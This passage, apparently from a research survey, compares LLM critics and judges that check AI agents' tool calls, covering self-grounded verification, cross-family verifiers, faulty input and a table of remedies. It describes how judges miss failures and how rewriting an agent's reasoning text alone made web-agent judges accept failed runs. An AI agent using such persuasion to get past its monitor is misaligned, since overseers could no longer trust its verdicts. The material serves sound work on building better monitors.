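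In their remedy, self-grounded verification, the model first receives the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then sees what the agent did. The table gives the results with the usual single step and with the expectations written first.

| Judge | Failed runs caught, single step | Failed runs caught, expectations first | Successful runs accepted, single step | Successful runs accepted, expectations first |
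|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 70% | 93% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

Using a judge from a different model family didn't prevent the bias. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the website agent, caught more failures than Qwen3-235B or GPT-4.1 mini. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from one model didn't help either, because most of the votes had the same bias. Persuasive reasoning by the agents wasn't the cause, since the judges didn't see their explanations. The bias also affected live supervision of the website agent, which had a success rate of 45% alone, 46% with the single-step judge and 54% with the judge that wrote its expectations first.

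It is uncertain how far this carries over to single tool calls. Andrade and colleagues' judges saw screenshots of everything the agent had done, including the results. Saeidi and colleagues tested large prompted critics on individual actions before execution, and these critics made the opposite mistake, rejecting too many correct actions.

### Same-model and different-model critics

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared solvers and verifiers among 37 open models on nine sets of questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They calculated the verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all the solver's answers that are right. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain is roughly how much accuracy improves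 when the solver tries again until the verifier accepts an answer.

The gain was largest when the verifier came from a different family and smallest when a model verified its own answers. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Training a model to reason made it better at judging other families' answers but more likely to accept its own wrong ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already done much of the checking while solving a problem. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

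*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) made a similar comparison on 30 samples of Claude Opus 4.6's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. GPT-5.4's reviews had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 32.3%. This was not significantly better than the 28.6% for Claude reviewing in a new session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weak outside reviewer, offered no advantage, with a score of 24.0%.

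The two stronger models, Claude and GPT-5.4, found partly different errors. One review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two from Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews from GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some or all of the benefit could come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Findings were matched to planted errors automatically, and 56.7% was the best result among several possible pairings, the lowest of which found 44.7%.

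An outside model also has its own blind spots. About 9% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, usually a false claim that a feature or tool did not exist. A critic of tool calls could make the same mistake about a tool newer than its training data.

Evidence from tool calls is thin, and no published test seems to have changed the critic's model family while holding its ability constant. Ta and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the actor and compared GPT-4o with o3-mini as the reviewer, using the same prompt. With o3-mini, accuracy was 0.8 points higher on BFCL's tool-use suite and 0.6 points higher on cases where no tool fitted. Both models come from OpenAI, and o3-mini also reasons before answering, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model family. Saeidi and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the actor and found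 that GPT-4.1 did no better as a critic than Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the actor's family.

### When the input is at fault

Changing the model has a limited effect if many of the actor's errors come from something wrong in the input. Let *s* be the share of its errors that come from faulty input the critic also receives, and suppose the critic accepts all of these and misses a share *m* of the rest. Then

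share missed = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

If *s* is 40% and *m* is 20%, the critic misses 52% of the errors. Even a perfect critic with the same input would miss 40%.

Ma and colleagues' results fit this pattern. All seven of their critics had trouble with correct values whose source was hidden, and adding a reference derived from the full history helped without changing the critics.

A critic that lacks a fact can sometimes compensate by objecting that nobody has established it. Ta and colleagues' reviewer did this when an agent tried to book a flight without checking for a free seat. But the critic has to notice that the fact is missing, and a shortened search result may not show that anything was left out.

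A misleading tool description is harder to work around, because actor and critic both rely on it to know what the tool does. Ta and colleagues' longer prompts instruct the reviewer to judge from the conversation and the tool documentation and to ignore outside facts. This is sensible because it stops the reviewer from inventing requirements. But if the description of `money_transfer` said that it asks a contact for money, an actor that followed it would send Daniel $30 instead of requesting it, and a critic that followed it would approve. Reading the description more carefully would not prevent the mistake, so the developer has to correct the description or test what the tool does.

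This follows from how critics work, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. In Sawarni and colleagues' tests with scrambled documentation, only the actor saw the scrambled text.

### How a second pass can still help

A critic can help even when it shares the actor's weights. Using GPT-4o to review a GPT-4o actor's tool calls raised average success on τ²-bench by 7 points, apparently by reducing errors about policies and context rather than wrong-tool errors or argument mismatches. If so, the correlation between the actor's and critic's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake as well as on the two models.

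One likely reason is that the critic has a different task. The actor has to choose the next step, the tool and its arguments while keeping track of a long policy, so it can overlook a rule that it would apply correctly if asked. The critic only has to check whether the policy allows one proposed call yet, so it may easily notice the rule the actor overlooked. If the model misread the user's sentence when acting, however, the critic may misread it in the same way, because it has to read that sentence to judge the call.

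*VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, lists several ways a model can improve on its own work. Several attempts at the same task may disagree, which shows the verifier where to look. The verifier can concentrate on one claim and look up its source or recalculate it. It can also follow a written list of checks drawn from past failures, including requirements that every attempt omitted. A critic that checks single tool calls can use the list and the lookups without changing the actor, but it can use disagreement only if the actor proposes more than one call.

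Self-grounded verification also improves results by asking a different question, since the same model writes the expectations and judges the run. But the wording of the question can bias the verdict. TwinCheck's prompt named a supposed fault in the actor's call, and the critic then accepted all 71 alternatives it was offered.

### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Can fix | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
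| A new conversation for the critic | Leniency towards a call in the model's own earlier turn | Misreadings that the model repeats |
| Another model family | Errors particular to one model or its training | Errors common to many models, and faults in the input |
| Fuller evidence | Missing history, outdated state, poor documentation | Misreadings of text that both models have |
| Hiding the proposed call until the critic has written what it expects | The pull of a plausible wrong value | Mistakes that the critic makes unaided |
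| Hiding the actor's reasoning | Persuasion by claims that nothing supports | The pull of the proposed call itself |
| A check outside any model | Whatever ordinary code can test | What the user meant |

Giving the critic fuller evidence and hiding the proposal from it work best together. Asking a critic to write its own answer first barely helped in Ma and colleagues' tests, because the critic still had only the shortened history. The same idea helped a great deal in Andrade and colleagues' tests, probably because the task and general knowledge were enough to describe a good attempt. Hiding the proposal helps a critic use information from its training or its input, so it does little for a value the critic has no way to find.

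*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested judges of web agents and found that they accepted more failed runs when only the reasoning text was changed and the actions stayed the same. This is a good reason to hide the actor's reasoning from the critic or to check it against other evidence. But a developer who removes text for this reason can create a new gap, as Claude Code does by also hiding most tool results from its classifier.

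A check that doesn't use a model shares no training with the actor. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that an evaluator should grade signals recorded in external systems instead of the agent's own account. Before a tool call that exchanges an order, for example, that could mean querying the order's status in the database. In *ToolLoop* (2026), a model verifier that screened generated tool calls agreed with human annotators on 94 of 100 examples. Some of the disagreements involved fractional numbers where the tool required an integer, an error that ordinary code would catch every time with a schema check. Others involved place names that were not cities where the argument called for a city, an error that is much harder to catch by examining the structure of a call.

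To choose among the remedies, a developer can collect wrong calls that the critic accepted and repeat the review, changing one thing at a time. If another model given the same input rejects a call, the weakness is at least partly in the first critic. If several models accept the call until they receive the full history, the original input left out information they needed. The wrong calls should all come from this actor, and the sample should also include some correct calls so that a critic that rejects more of everything isn't mistaken for a better one.
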